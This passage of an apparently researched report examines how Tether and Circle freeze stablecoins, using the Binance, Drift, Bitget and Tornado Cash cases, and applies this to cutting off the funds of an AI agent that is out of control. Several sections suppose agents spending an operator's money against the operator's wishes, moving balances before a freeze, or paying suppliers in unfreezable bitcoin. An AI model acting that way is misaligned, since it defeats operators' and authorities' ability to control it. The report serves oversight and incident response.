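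USDT's code fits the duty to be able to burn tokens better than Circle's does. This difference can matter to victims. In August 2025 a Wisconsin county court ordered Circle to freeze tokens that a man had lost to a romance scam, and Circle did so. According to COIN360, a judge ordered Circle in December to burn the tokens and issue the same amount to the county sheriff, and Circle refused. *Circle Under Fresh Pressure over Victim-Recovery Process in Stolen USDC Cases* puts the amount at about 381,000 USDC and reports that Circle said the court had no jurisdiction.

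The technical obstacle cannot be the whole explanation, because Circle has found ways around it for the federal government. According to a US Department of Justice court filing, the government received the dollar value of some frozen USDC in October 2023, after a federal seizure warrant. The offer of replacement tokens in the Binance case achieves the same result. A state or local authority that wants Circle to hand over an agent's money, not just freeze it, should therefore consider bringing in federal prosecutors.

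### An address with no owner and nobody to accuse

Neither Circle's policy nor the Act's definition of a lawful order mentions AI agents. Under that definition, an order must specify accounts but need not name a person, so an exact list of addresses and blockchains should meet the requirement. It is harder to find a court or agency with a legal reason to make the order.

American law lets the government sue property directly through civil forfeiture. The defendant in the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem* (2024) is "2,546,415.01 USDT" that investigators had seized from two Binance accounts. Prosecutors do not need to charge anyone, but they must link the property to a crime. A US Department of Justice (2025) complaint cites the provision covering property involved in money laundering or traceable to it.

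An agent's wallet could meet that test if the agent holds stolen money, or if a thief is using the agent. It is much less clear that the test covers an agent that keeps paying for its own server with money its operator gave it. Nobody has stolen anything, and for offences such as wire fraud, a prosecutor would have to show that some person intended to deceive. The agent may be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the source of its money.

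A theft victim can also go to court. On Binance's application, a court in Abu Dhabi issued a worldwide freezing order against the unknown thieves. The German article *Stablecoins* (2026) reports that the order covers up to $6.5 billion and that Binance served it over the blockchain on about 26,000 addresses. The thieves had until 30 November to disclose their assets under oath, which an AI agent could not do. The order had practical force because it required 18 companies, including Circle, to keep existing freezes in place, as CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports.

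An operator who has lost control of an agent could try the same approach, since the money in the wallet belongs to the operator. This would not work for an agent that has no known operator and earned its money from customers, because nobody has an obvious claim to that money and there may be no plaintiff.

Sanctions are also poorly suited to such an agent. OFAC listed the two addresses in April 2026 because it considered them the property of Iran's central bank. This kind of listing starts from a named target, which an address with no known owner lacks.

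The table gives my reading of how the issuers' rules and these court cases apply to an AI agent. It does not record past decisions about agents.

| Situation | Tether | Circle | Possible court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent holds stolen money, or a thief controls it | Can freeze on a verified police request | Can freeze on a legal order, and perhaps on a police request | Civil forfeiture, or a freezing order for the victim |
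| The agent is spending its operator's money against the operator's wishes | May freeze at its own discretion | No clear ground without an order | A freezing order for the operator |
| The agent earned its money, and nobody knows who runs it | May freeze at its own discretion | No clear ground | None obvious unless the agent's activity involves a crime |
| The address belongs to a sanctioned person or organization | Freezes as a matter of policy | Must comply with US sanctions | None needed |

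The middle two rows matter most for AI safety. In both, an agent could be out of control without anyone having committed an offence, and whether its money is frozen would depend on which stablecoin it holds. Most x402 payments are in USDC, whose issuer, Circle, has the stricter rule on when it will freeze an address. Circle's exception for threats to the network may not apply, because its example is an attack on the token itself, and an agent buying computer time would not be attacking the token.

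### How often the issuers do it

According to BlockSec's count of every USDT freeze on Ethereum and Tron in 2025, Tether froze 4,163 addresses holding $1.26 billion. Of these, 3,506 were on Tron. The average balance was about $613,000 on Ethereum and $243,000 on Tron. Tether froze 1,158 of the addresses in July, which BlockSec attributes to a coordinated police operation.

| Issuer and period | Addresses frozen | Value frozen |
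|---|---|---|
| Tether, 2023 to 2025 | 7,268 | $3.29 billion |
| Tether, 2025 only | 4,163 | $1.26 billion |
| Tether, first half of 2026 | 2,463 | $1.66 billion |
| Circle, up to early 2026 | 372 | $109 million |
| Circle, after the Binance theft | 36 | $1.1 billion |

Tether froze more money in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but at far fewer addresses. A few very large freezes, including the $344 million in April, explain much of the difference. BlockSec's tracker showed $5.69 billion frozen at 9,597 addresses on 26 July. Tether claimed a total of more than $7 billion at the end of October, which roughly matches BlockSec's figure plus the $1.5 billion from the Binance theft.

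BlockSec and AMLBot both report that Circle froze 372 addresses, but BlockSec gives this as the total for 2023 to 2025 and AMLBot as the total since USDC began. I would trust AMLBot, since the figure comes from its own public record of freezes. Either way, Tether froze about thirty times as much money, far more than the difference in size between the two tokens would explain. Circle later froze ten times as much in a single case as in all its earlier cases combined.

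According to BlockSec's report for 2025, Tether destroyed $698 million of USDT that year, equal to 55.6% of the value it froze that year. Many of the destroyed tokens must have come from earlier freezes, because Tether typically burns tokens six to eighteen months after freezing them. The percentage therefore doesn't show that Tether destroyed more than half of the tokens it froze in 2025. BlockSec makes this point in its 2026 guide, but the British law firm EMM Legal still says in *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* that more than half of all frozen USDT was destroyed.

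EMM Legal also writes that only 3.6% of frozen addresses "have ever been removed" from the list. That percentage covers only 2025, when Tether froze 4,163 addresses and released 150 of them before the year ended. An address frozen in December had only a few weeks to be released and counted. Tether made 383 removals in 2025, and 231 of them were of addresses frozen in earlier years. BlockSec mentions that Tether removed two addresses on Tron and then put them back, which may account for the remaining two removals.

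A holder's chance of winning an appeal is unknown, because nobody has published how many holders asked for a release. The 3.6% release rate counts every frozen address, including many whose holders had little reason to complain. A third of the addresses were empty when Tether froze them, and another 308 held $100 or less. If all 150 released addresses held more than that, the release rate among addresses with more than $100 would be about 6%.

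Tether made 22% of its 2025 freezes on Saturdays and only 2% on Sundays. The difference may reflect when the police send their requests or how Tether groups them, so it does not prove that Tether is hard to reach on Sundays. A responder should still find out before the weekend who answers requests.

### How a holder can contest a freeze

The holder of a frozen address first has to find out who requested the freeze, because that determines who can undo it. Tether does not publish its reasons for individual freezes. The holder can check public sanctions lists and court filings for the address and ask Tether directly, but may find nothing.

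With Tether there are three main routes:

- **A petition to Tether.** The holder proves their identity and documents where the money came from, what the transactions were for and who benefits from them. EMM Legal considers this the most efficient route when Tether acted on its own initiative.
- **An approach to the agency.** If police asked for the freeze, Tether will generally defer to them, so the holder has to persuade the investigators.
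- **A court case.** The holder can sue Tether, or claim to be an innocent owner if the US government has filed for forfeiture. If a burn is imminent, the holder can ask a court for an emergency injunction to prevent it.

Speed matters because a burn is final, and afterwards the holder can only claim compensation, which EMM Legal regards as much harder to win. Among addresses that Tether released in the same year, the median wait was 18 days and the longest was 278. Some customers told Weeks and Kharif that Tether charged a fee for returning their tokens.

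Petitioning Circle is less promising. Its policy allows it to lift a freeze when the authority formally confirms that the order no longer applies, or when a security incident has ended, so the holder has to go back to the court or agency. However, Circle released one of the 16 business wallets without any public explanation, according to Coinspeaker's *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash*.

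An AI agent cannot take any of these steps alone, because each requires a person or company that can prove its identity and claim the money. If an agent is frozen by mistake, its operator could use records of what the agent was told to do, what it bought and who paid it as evidence. Without those records, the operator might have to explain thousands of small purchases from the ledger, which shows the amounts but not the reasons.

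Sellers may need such records too. If investigators trace money forward from an agent's frozen address, they will next reach the businesses the agent paid, which may have had no way to know that their customer was an AI.

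## What fast freezes have caught, missed and hit by mistake

Large thefts are the best available evidence of how quickly issuers act. The largest was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The thieves were people, not AI agents. The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a hacking group that works for the North Korean state, though North Korea denies involvement. Software moved much of the money afterwards, which led some observers to suspect AI agents. *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (The Block, 2026) reports that Elliptic, a firm that traces crypto payments, rejected this. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson said that the same amounts recurred at the same intervals, and that test payments and round-number top-ups pointed to people making decisions while scripts did the repetitive work.

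A freeze works the same way on an agent's address as on a thief's, because the token contract doesn't distinguish between them. But issuers are less likely to act as quickly against an agent. When billions left Binance, the world's largest exchange, anyone watching the ledger could see it, and Binance could call Tether, Circle and the FBI. An agent that moves $1,000 sets off no alarm, and there may be no victim to report it.

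Thieves also have to turn crypto into cash without getting caught. On 6 November Elliptic estimated that the Binance thieves had cashed out only a "negligible amount". An agent may not need cash, since it can pay some suppliers directly, as Molty21 did when it bought a server and model credits with bitcoin. An agent could therefore use money that escapes a freeze sooner than a thief could.

### The first four hours

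Binance held the keys to the stolen money and said it had found no evidence that any of them leaked. According to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist*, its co-chief executive Richard Teng said the hackers had manipulated the system for approving transactions, so that money left without passing the normal controls. Binance's later report describes months of preparation and lists compromised internal AI tools among the ways in. A provider's power to refuse a signature gives little protection once somebody else controls the approval system, and by then only the issuers could stop the stablecoins.

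The timeline below draws on Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which takes its times mostly from the tracing firm TRM Labs, and on Freedom Bunker's *Binance Investigates Possible Hack After Billions Transferred Out* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | The theft begins; the thieves take 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million, within four minutes |
| 20:24 | On Ethereum, 167,464 ether and 1.615 billion USDT, among other tokens, go to a new address |
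| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971 million USDT in the main receiving wallet |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:24 | Binance deletes from its public post the statement that it had "not confirmed any impact to user funds" |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |
| 23:35 | Binance reports $2.54 billion frozen |
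| 00:30 | TRM counts $2.7 billion frozen |

Tether said it froze the money within 30 minutes of the incident, according to The Paypers, but TRM measured 37 minutes from the Ethereum transfer, which came 19 minutes after the theft began. Tether may have counted from when it heard about the theft. That would be a fair measure of Tether's response, but a responder needs to know how long the thieves had the money, which was between 37 and 56 minutes depending on the network.

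A request to freeze the receiving address could not have helped before 20:24, because the thieves had not yet used it. The only address on Ethereum that an issuer could have frozen in advance was Binance's own. At 22:26, World Liberty froze the USD1 left in the compromised Binance wallet. If someone steals an agent's key, the operator can likewise ask for a freeze on the agent's address before the thief empties it, provided the operator can do without that money for a while.

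The issuers froze the funds without waiting to learn how much was missing, because they needed only the addresses. Both large freezes came at least 20 minutes before Binance withdrew its reassuring statement. Even after the freezes, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, guessed that the losses were "a bit higher" than $1 billion, according to Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026). His guess was too low by a factor of six.

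Almost all of the freezing happened that night. TRM counted $2.7 billion frozen four hours and 25 minutes after the theft began. Elliptic's total was $2.85 billion at the start of November and unchanged on 20 November. Someone cutting off an agent should therefore put most of the effort into the first few hours, and send issuers each new address as it appears instead of collecting a complete list first.

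### Why the totals differ

Estimates of the theft rose during the first day as trackers added more blockchains. Chainalysis, another tracing firm, first estimated $5.912 billion and later $6.4 billion. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* quotes TRM's figure of $6.36 billion across ten blockchains. Binance says about $6.3 billion and Elliptic $6.43 billion. Apart from Chainalysis's first estimate, these figures differ by about 2%, which could easily be because the firms valued the stolen crypto at different prices.

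The frozen totals look further apart, but most of the difference comes from timing and from whose freezes each total includes:

| Frozen total | Whose count | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | Early posts online | The two freezes at 21:01 and 21:04 |
| $2.4 billion | Tether's and Circle's announcements added together | Those two issuers only |
| $2.54 billion | Binance, 23:35 | All issuers, as far as Binance had verified |
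| $2.7 billion | TRM, 00:30 | Four stablecoins, plus about $30 million on the Arbitrum network |
| $2.85 billion | Elliptic, in November | Frozen or seized assets of every kind |
| About $3 billion | Binance and Chainalysis, 30 October | A rounded figure that may include money found but not yet frozen |

Business Today's *Binance confirms $2.54 billion frozen amid potential crypto heist* quotes a Binance post that mentions "differing figures circulating publicly", including the $1.8 billion. The Korea Times describes Binance's $3 billion figure as money the company had "located" with its partners, while Binance's own post calls it frozen. Elliptic's $2.85 billion is the better figure because Elliptic verified it and it held steady for weeks.

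How much of that each issuer froze is less certain. Tether announced that it had frozen more than 1.567 billion USDT, but TRM counted about 1.77 billion. Circle announced more than $800 million, and TRM counted just under $825 million. But US prosecutors later asked for $1.1 billion in frozen USDC. Circle may have frozen more addresses later, or the thieves may have bought USDC with other stolen tokens. The total changes little either way, since TRM's figures for the two companies add up to about $2.6 billion, and Tether's figure plus the prosecutors' comes to about $2.7 billion.

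### What share the freezes stopped

Dividing $2.85 billion by $6.43 billion gives 44%, and TRM's figures give 42%. Neither percentage is a good guide to what would happen to a particular agent, because the share depends heavily on what the agent holds.

The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026) reports that about $2.68 billion of the frozen value, or 94%, was in stablecoins. The Turkish article *Binance'ten çalınan kriptolarda yeni ayrıntı* gives Elliptic's estimate that the thieves converted about $786 million of stablecoins into other assets before the freezes. Together these figures imply that the thieves took about $3.47 billion in stablecoins and $2.96 billion in other assets, so the freezes stopped 77% of the stablecoins and 6% of the rest.

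The share can also be estimated token by token:

| Asset | First large freeze | Frozen | Gone before the freeze | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | 21:04 | $823 million | None | 100% |
| USDT | 21:01 | $1.57 to $1.77 billion | About $740 million | About 70% |
| RLUSD | 22:01 | $40.5 million | $48 million | 46% |
| Bitcoin, XRP and Solana's SOL | None possible by an issuer | None | Not applicable | 0% |

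The USDT row assumes that all of the $786 million was USDT except the $48 million in RLUSD that Novaknown reports. The thieves may also have converted other stablecoins, which would raise the USDT share a little.

Circle froze all the stolen USDC, even though it acted three minutes after Tether, because the thieves had not yet started selling it. They may have sold Tether's token first because they expected Circle to be slower, as it had been after the theft from Drift Protocol in April. If so, the next thieves may sell USDC first.

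The USDT transfers show how much a holder can move before a freeze. About 1.615 billion USDT reached the new address at 20:24. Over the next 37 minutes the holder moved out an average of $17 million a minute, leaving 971 million. Tether froze some of that money at other addresses, but it would have frozen more by acting sooner. Ripple took almost an hour longer than Tether and Circle to act, and missed more than half of the stolen RLUSD.

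In their hurry, the thieves exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for ether worth $285 million, a loss of 12%, according to Chainalysis. An agent trying to avoid a freeze would face a similar choice between keeping stablecoins that could be frozen and selling them at a bad price, although small amounts normally trade close to the market price. A responder estimating how long an agent's money will last should not assume that such losses will shorten that time much.

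A 40-minute delay before a freeze matters little if an agent is only making x402 purchases. An agent that bought a three-cent page every second would spend $72 in that time. But an agent can send its whole balance to another address in one transfer, so all of it could be lost before the freeze.

### The money that nobody froze

TRM estimated that the thieves were left with more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion. Elliptic put the value of assets that no issuer can freeze higher, at about $3.25 billion, because it also counted XRP and other assets.

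Money that escapes a freeze has not necessarily been spent. According to The Block, almost all the stolen bitcoin was still in the 19 bitcoin addresses on the FBI's list three days after the theft. But the amount unaccounted for has grown. On 6 November Elliptic traced $3.11 billion to addresses linked to the theft. Together with the $2.85 billion frozen, that left $470 million unaccounted for, and The Block could not tell whether falling prices or cashing out explained it. By 20 November, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*, the linked addresses held about $2.35 billion, which leaves $1.23 billion unaccounted for by the same calculation.

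Price changes may account for part of that, and Elliptic still saw little evidence of conversion into cash. For a responder watching an agent, the trend matters more than its cause, because estimates of the agent's remaining money become less reliable every week even if nobody makes a mistake.

The number of addresses linked to the theft grew faster than anyone could publish lists of them. On 31 October the FBI named 628 addresses, of which 608 were on Ethereum, 19 on Bitcoin and one on Solana. Two days later Elliptic had linked about 12,000 wallets to the theft, including some 7,700 on Tron, where the FBI had listed none. The total passed 27,000 by 20 November.

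A correct list of addresses can stop a transfer only if somebody is able to refuse it. The only Solana address on the FBI's list held about 970,000 SOL, worth $96 million. The day after the FBI published the address, half of the SOL left it within an hour.

Court authorization came after the issuers' freezes. Interfax-Ukraine's *Майже половину активів, викрадених під час хакерської атаки на Binance, вдалося заморозити* reports a US Justice Department statement that more than $2.7 billion was frozen, and that the department had court authority to seize or block more than $1.2 billion of it. The other $1.5 billion or so, close to Tether's own figure, was therefore frozen without an American court's authority at that point.

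The Abu Dhabi court that issued Binance's worldwide freezing order scheduled a 1 December hearing on handing over the assets that 18 companies were already holding. According to UA.News, the order forbids the thieves from moving assets on exchanges but cannot block transfers from wallets they control. Such an order can help an operator recover frozen money but would not stop an agent from spending ether.

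### Bybit, Drift and Bitget

The same group had carried out an earlier theft, so the thieves' skill is unlikely to explain the difference in recovery. TraderTraitor stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, almost all of it in ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. Lyngaas (2025), in *North Korean hackers steal record $1.5 billion in single crypto hack*, reported that security experts had helped recover about $43 million, or 3%, in the first days. Elliptic knew of another $243,000. Novaknown concludes that Binance recovered so much more because much of its loss was in tokens with an issuer, not because it responded better.

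Even an instant response from Tether and Circle would have changed little at Bybit. That doesn't explain what happened at Drift, a trading service on Solana, where most of the loss was in USDC and nearly all of it got away.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) reports that thieves drained $285 million from Drift on 1 April in about 12 minutes, after three weeks of preparation. They then moved some $230 million in USDC over about six hours, and Circle did not freeze it. If the thieves moved the USDC at an even pace and Circle had acted after 40 minutes, as it did for Binance, it would have caught about $204 million, or 72% of the total stolen.

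Circle had the same technical power to freeze wallets in April as in October, but the legal basis differed, or at least Circle's view of it did. After Drift, Jeremy Allaire defended Circle by saying that it freezes wallets when law enforcement or the courts direct it to. For Binance, he said that Circle had acted "in coordination with law enforcement", according to ETV Bharat's *Binance Flags 'Potential Security Issue'* (2026). The speed in October therefore probably depended on how quickly US agencies became involved.

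The Binance theft was also 22 times the size of Drift's, and the Drift theft had led to a lawsuit over Circle's failure to act. An issuer that can be sued for doing nothing has more reason to freeze early, though it can also be sued for freezing the wrong person. One case is not enough to tell how much each of these differences mattered.

Whichever explanation is right, someone whose agent holds USDC should contact a law enforcement agency at the same time as they ask Circle for a freeze, because a request from the operator alone resembles the Drift case more than the Binance one.

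Freezes also caught almost nothing after the theft from the exchange Bitget in September 2026. CoinGape's *Binance Hack Update* (2026) puts the loss at $388 million, and issuers froze only about $318,000, less than a tenth of one percent. The share could be that low because the alert came late, the funds were converted quickly, or most of the stolen assets had no issuer, but the total alone doesn't show which.

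The unfrozen Bitget money helped investigators. The independent investigator ZachXBT found that some of it had reached the same address as money from Binance, and Chainalysis relied on this link between the two thefts when it blamed TraderTraitor. An agent's unfrozen addresses are also worth tracing, because a payment from one of them may lead to an address that nobody had connected with the agent.

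### Freezes that hit the wrong holders

In March 2026, Circle froze the 16 business wallets in the sealed New York case. One of them was a bridge, which holds tokens for many users at once, so freezing it could affect people who had no part in the case. Days or weeks later, Circle did not freeze the Drift money.

Circle says it acts on legal orders, and this freeze involved a case before a court. That rule contributed both to Circle freezing wallets that businesses used every day, because a court backed the request, and to it leaving stolen money alone when there was no order.

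A basic check of the ledger would often help, because a business wallet usually has a long history of payments to and from many unrelated addresses, while the wallet that received the Binance money was new. Agents complicate this check, because an agent that sells through x402 also receives small payments from many strangers. A responder should ask the wallet company what an address is before sending it to an issuer.

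When 27,000 wallets are linked to one theft, investigators are also more likely to include someone who received stolen tokens innocently, for example through a private trade, as Daodu (2026) warns in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*. The risk is lowest in the first hour, when the money has passed through few hands, which is another reason to act early and to demand more evidence for each address added later.

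Stopping a whole service affects far more people than a mistaken freeze. Binance, which has 335 million registered users, suspended all deposits and withdrawals on the night of the theft, while Circle's freezes in the case covered 36 addresses. Novaknown reports that Binance customers who had borrowed to trade could not add money to protect their positions, which Binance then closed at a loss to them. The lending service Aave also froze some of its markets, which blocked users who had nothing to do with the theft.

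Binance had good reason to suspend withdrawals, because it could not yet trust its own approval system. On 30 October it hoped to resume them within 48 hours, but a week later it was still working to reopen them for several coins. If a wallet company suspended its whole agent platform, its customers might also wait longer than the company expected.

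## Tornado Cash: what happened when code was sanctioned

Issuers could freeze stolen stablecoins after the Binance theft because they administer the USDC and USDT contracts. Some smart contracts have no administrator. In August 2022, the US government tried to stop a group of these by putting Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. This led to a court ruling, a criminal trial and several studies of the sanctions' effects.

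Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that makes it hard to tell who paid whom. Users deposit a standard amount, such as one ether, into a shared pool, and each can later withdraw the same amount to a different address. The ledger shows every deposit and withdrawal but not which ones match, so a pool with more users hides each of them better. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the developers could at first change the pool contracts but gave up that power in 2020, in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants. This made at least twenty contracts, including the pools, permanently unchangeable. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members vote using a token called TORN, can still alter some optional features but not the pools.

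### The listing, and two issuers' responses

On 8 August 2022 the U.S. Treasury (2022) barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, which it accused of laundering more than $7 billion since 2019. The three thefts it named total about $559 million: $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus, $96 million from a service called Harmony and $7.8 million from another called Nomad. The $7 billion probably includes lawful deposits. Willett notes that nearly a quarter of the money sent to such "mixers" in 2022 was tied to laundering, and that one of the plaintiffs had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

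Brian Nelson, a Treasury under secretary, complained that Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls". That was a reasonable complaint about the people behind the website and the optional services, but it made no sense for the pools, because by then nobody had been able to add controls to them for two years.

OFAC listed the website, 37 contracts and a donation address. In November it replaced that list with 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an organization that its DAO runs. People with money in the pools could apply for a licence to withdraw it.

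Circle complied with the sanctions on the day they were announced. The Block's *Circle freezes USDC funds in Tornado Cash's US Treasury-sanctioned wallets* reports that Circle froze at least 75,000 USDC, and that the frozen addresses included Tornado Cash's USDC pool, so ordinary depositors might be unable to withdraw. Circle did not run Tornado Cash, and nobody could change the pool's code, but Circle could still freeze the pool's USDC because the balance was recorded in Circle's own contract. The amount was tiny compared with the ether in the other pools, which Circle could not freeze.

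Tether did not freeze the listed addresses. It said on 24 August that no US agency had asked it to, according to The Block's *Tether says it's not freezing Tornado Cash addresses* (2022). Forkast quotes Tether as saying that acting alone could be "highly disruptive and reckless" and might interfere with investigations. Tether did say that it screened its own customers and would not send money to sanctioned addresses. It kept this policy until December 2023, so for sixteen months a listed address could still spend USDT but not USDC.

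### Why the court decided that the code was not property

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury within about a month of the sanctions. A district court in Texas ruled for the Treasury in August 2023. On 26 November 2024, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision.

The main statute in the case is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

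1. The Act lets the president block only property.
2. The Act does not define property, so the word has its ordinary meaning, which is something that a person can own.
3. Owning something requires at least some control over it, and usually the ability to keep other people from using it.
4. Since 2020 nobody has been able to change, remove or control the pool contracts, or keep anyone from using them.
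5. Nobody can own the pool contracts, so they are not property and OFAC had no power to block them.

For the second premise, Willett relied on dictionaries from around 1977 and on the Treasury's own brief, which also connected property with ownership. The district court had deferred to OFAC's definition of property, but the appeals court could not, because the Supreme Court had ruled earlier in 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, that courts must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

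The Treasury pointed out that OFAC's regulations define property to include services and "contracts of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that everything on OFAC's list is something a person can own, so the list does not widen the meaning of property. He also found that the pools are neither contracts nor services. A contract needs two parties, and nobody is on the other side of an unchangeable program. A service involves human effort, whereas the pools are more like a tool that somebody uses to provide one.

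The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it, but nobody can unplug the pools. Even if Tornado Cash's developers wanted to keep North Korean users out, he wrote, they "would be powerless to stop them".

The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as the owner of a patent profits from an invention. Willett found that the fees came from a separate contract that people could still change, and that the Treasury had not shown that any foreign national received them.

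The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute because it describes how the code works. However, Willett went too far in writing that the sanctions did not stop North Korean hackers from retrieving their assets. That was true of ether, but Circle's freeze blocked withdrawals from the USDC pool.

The third premise is more open to challenge. A government can forbid its citizens to deal with something whether or not anyone controls it, and the Treasury's ban applied to Americans who used the pools. If control is the test, developers can also put a tool beyond this kind of sanction by permanently giving up control of it. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's authority, but said that only Congress could change the law, which was written in 1977.

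### What the Treasury can still sanction

The ruling covers only the unchangeable contracts. Willett distinguished them from contracts that someone manages, since an operator who can alter or disconnect a contract can also obey an order. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's commentary, notes that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, and that the court's reasoning would not seem to protect those DAOs. OFAC can still sanction people and organizations, and it had listed the Lazarus Group before Tornado Cash.

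Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that OFAC could list, or whether it has an interest in the contracts. The case also did not concern coins. Money is the first example on OFAC's own list of property, so the law still allows OFAC to block ether that belongs to a sanctioned person, even if no company can freeze it.

The Treasury did not appeal. On 21 March 2025, after more than two and a half years, it took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list. It presented the removal as its own choice, writing "We have exercised our discretion" and referring to novel legal and policy issues in a notice quoted in WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). The Supreme Court never considered the question, and other federal appeals courts do not have to follow the Fifth Circuit.

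### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Prosecutors also pursued the developers who wrote the code. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022 on money-laundering charges, and a year later US prosecutors charged Roman Semenov and Roman Storm.

A Manhattan jury returned a split result on Storm in August 2025. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* sets out the three counts, all of them conspiracies:

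| Charge | What prosecutors alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | He knowingly helped criminals hide more than $1 billion | The jury could not agree |
| Running an unlicensed money-transmitting business | He helped run such a business through Tornado Cash | Guilty |
| Violating sanctions | He kept operating Tornado Cash after August 2022 | The jury could not agree |

Prosecutors asked to retry the two undecided counts, starting between 5 and 12 October 2026. They were still pursuing the sanctions count a year after the Treasury lifted the sanctions, so developers cannot assume that a delisting protects them from prosecution for what they did before it.

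Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him because the evidence was, he argued, legally insufficient. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* describes the April 2026 hearing. His lawyers said that maintaining a lawful tool for ordinary people does not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. Prosecutors replied that he had helped launderers and profited from them. The two sides also disputed whether the case belonged in New York. Failla said "This is a lot" and did not rule that day.

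As of April 2026, Storm stood convicted on one count, and the other two were awaiting a new jury. Judge Failla's decision or the October retrial could change his position, so it is worth checking the court's docket before citing the case.

The jury's disagreement leaves the law unclear on how much a developer must know about a program's users, and do for them, to be responsible for their crimes. This is the question that matters most for AI agents. Storm kept working on Tornado Cash after he gave up control of the pools, so the case against a developer who released an agent and then did nothing more would be different.

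### How far the sanctions reduced use

The most detailed measurements come from economists, three of whom work at central banks. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, collected every deposit to and withdrawal from Tornado Cash's active ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. They compared weekly averages before and after the announcement:

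| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | -74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | -69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | -76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | -63% |

Total transactions fell by 72% and stayed low through the end of the data. TORN's market value peaked the day before the announcement, then dropped by about 60% within days, so traders apparently had not expected the sanctions.

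Pool balances held up much better than traffic. The researchers report that balances in three of the four ether pools were higher after the sanctions than before, and conclude that Tornado Cash remained viable. But the largest pool's average balance fell by 4,314 ether, while the other three gained only 2,356 between them, so the four pools together held less than before. The "before" average also includes early 2020, when Tornado Cash was new and probably small, so a comparison with the months just before the sanctions might show a weaker recovery.

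The study has no comparison group of similar services that escaped sanctions, so some of the fall could reflect the general slump in crypto in 2022. Given the timing of the fall, the sanctions were probably the main cause, but the main Tornado Cash websites also went offline around then, and some exchanges began to block transactions involving the listed addresses. The researchers also could not tell which users were American, so they measured how much people cooperated with the sanctions, not how many broke the law.

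These details affect how far the 72% figure applies to software. A person may give up when the website they use disappears or a lawyer advises caution, but an AI agent does not need a website and, depending on its instructions, may not weigh the legal risk at all. A sanctions listing would probably deter agents less than it deterred people, unless the agent's operator or wallet company enforced it.

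### Why leaving transactions out of blocks only delayed them

The sanctions could also have worked through the computers that put transactions into blocks. If all of them had left out transactions involving the listed addresses, the pools' code would have remained in place but nobody could have used it.

Since September 2022, most Ethereum validators have used blocks assembled by companies called builders. A builder selects the transactions and offers the validator a payment to use the block. Another service, called a relay, checks the block and passes on the offer. The validator chooses an offer without seeing the transactions in the block.

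Several relays promised to reject blocks containing transactions that broke the sanctions. Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues found in *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) that these relays at first supplied more than 80% of the blocks that validators got through relays. The filtering was fairly reliable. Only 0.21% of blocks from Flashbots' relay contained such a transaction, compared with more than 14% from another relay, Manifold.

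Filters depend on an up-to-date list, however. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) reports that when OFAC changed its listing on 8 November 2022, every relay that claimed to comply let through transactions with the new addresses. These companies wanted to obey a public government list, and they would probably do worse with an agent's addresses, for which there is no official list.

Even a perfect filter at most relays would not have stopped the transactions. A transaction left out of one block can go into the next, 12 seconds later, and needs only one builder or validator to accept it. If each block independently has a probability *q* of excluding the transaction, the average wait is 1/(1 − *q*) blocks, and the chance that it is still waiting after *n* blocks is *q*ⁿ. After ten minutes, or 50 blocks, that chance is *q*⁵⁰.

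| Share of blocks that exclude the transaction | Average wait | Chance it is still waiting after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds | practically zero |
| 80% | 1 minute | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 89% | 1 minute 49 seconds | 0.3% |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 95% |
| 100% | It never goes through | 100% |

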